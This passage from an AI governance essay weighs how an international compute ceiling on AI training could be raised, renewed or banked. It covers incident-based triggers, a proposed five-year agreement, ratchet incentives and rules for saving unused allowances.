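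Finke grades several possible conditions for raising the ceiling. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it is a poor indicator of whether AI has become safe. Developers could also spend the last months preparing to expand as soon as the limit ends. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness would be a much more accurate condition, but countries might disagree about whether they had met it.

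Another option is to relax the limit if AI causes few serious incidents. Finke points out that someone who wanted to keep the limit could deliberately cause an incident. Developers, meanwhile, would have an incentive to hide incidents. According to Focal News, OpenAI later acknowledged 79 incidents besides the breaches of the summer of 2026, and California is suing the company partly for failing to disclose in time what had happened. A regulator that relied on incident counts would therefore need its own access to developers' records.

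Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If governments still disagreed after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it expire. A country could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build.

Writing the conditions later would let governments learn from the first years of the limit. But five years is a long time to hold a compute ceiling steady. Even if algorithms only doubled in efficiency each year, by the end developers could train a model under the ceiling that would have needed 32 times as much compute at the start. Finke accepts that a compute limit wouldn't stop AI from improving. I think an agreement that long would need a way to lower the ceiling as well as raise it.

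### Partial remedies

Long notice helps developers plan, but it does little to reduce the ratchet effect. If using more this year raises a developer's allowance three years from now, the developer still has a reason to use more, and the growth factor can outweigh the delay. Notice of a tighter limit also gives developers time to rush before it takes effect. The regulator could tighten the cap at short notice and loosen it at longer notice, although developers would stockpile chips while waiting for the looser cap.

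Outside triggers work better, as long as no developer can easily cause or prevent them. A legislature could write the formula into law and have an independent body supply the measurements. Officials would then have less room to punish a developer for what it revealed, and allowances could still change as algorithms changed. But the legislature could amend the formula, and a badly chosen measurement could do harm for years before the legislature acted.

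A regulator could also stop penalising unused allowances by treating every developer as if it had used its allowance in full. This would remove the reason to waste compute, but developers that no longer need their allowances would keep them, like the whiting permit holders who had left the fishery. A narrower version would protect allowances only during documented safety pauses. Some developers might relabel an ordinary lull as a safety pause, so auditors would have to check that the covered work had stopped.

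Letting developers save unused allowances would reward them for not wasting compute. If A could carry its 30 spare units into the second year under the rolling average, it would have 190 units, enough to meet its need for 180. In the third year, it would have 210 units, including the ten left over, almost as many as the 212.5 it would get by wasting compute in the first year. It would also avoid spending $30 million on worthless jobs. But a developer could save for several years and then train one enormous model, so the regulator would need to limit how much developers could save and how quickly they could use their savings.
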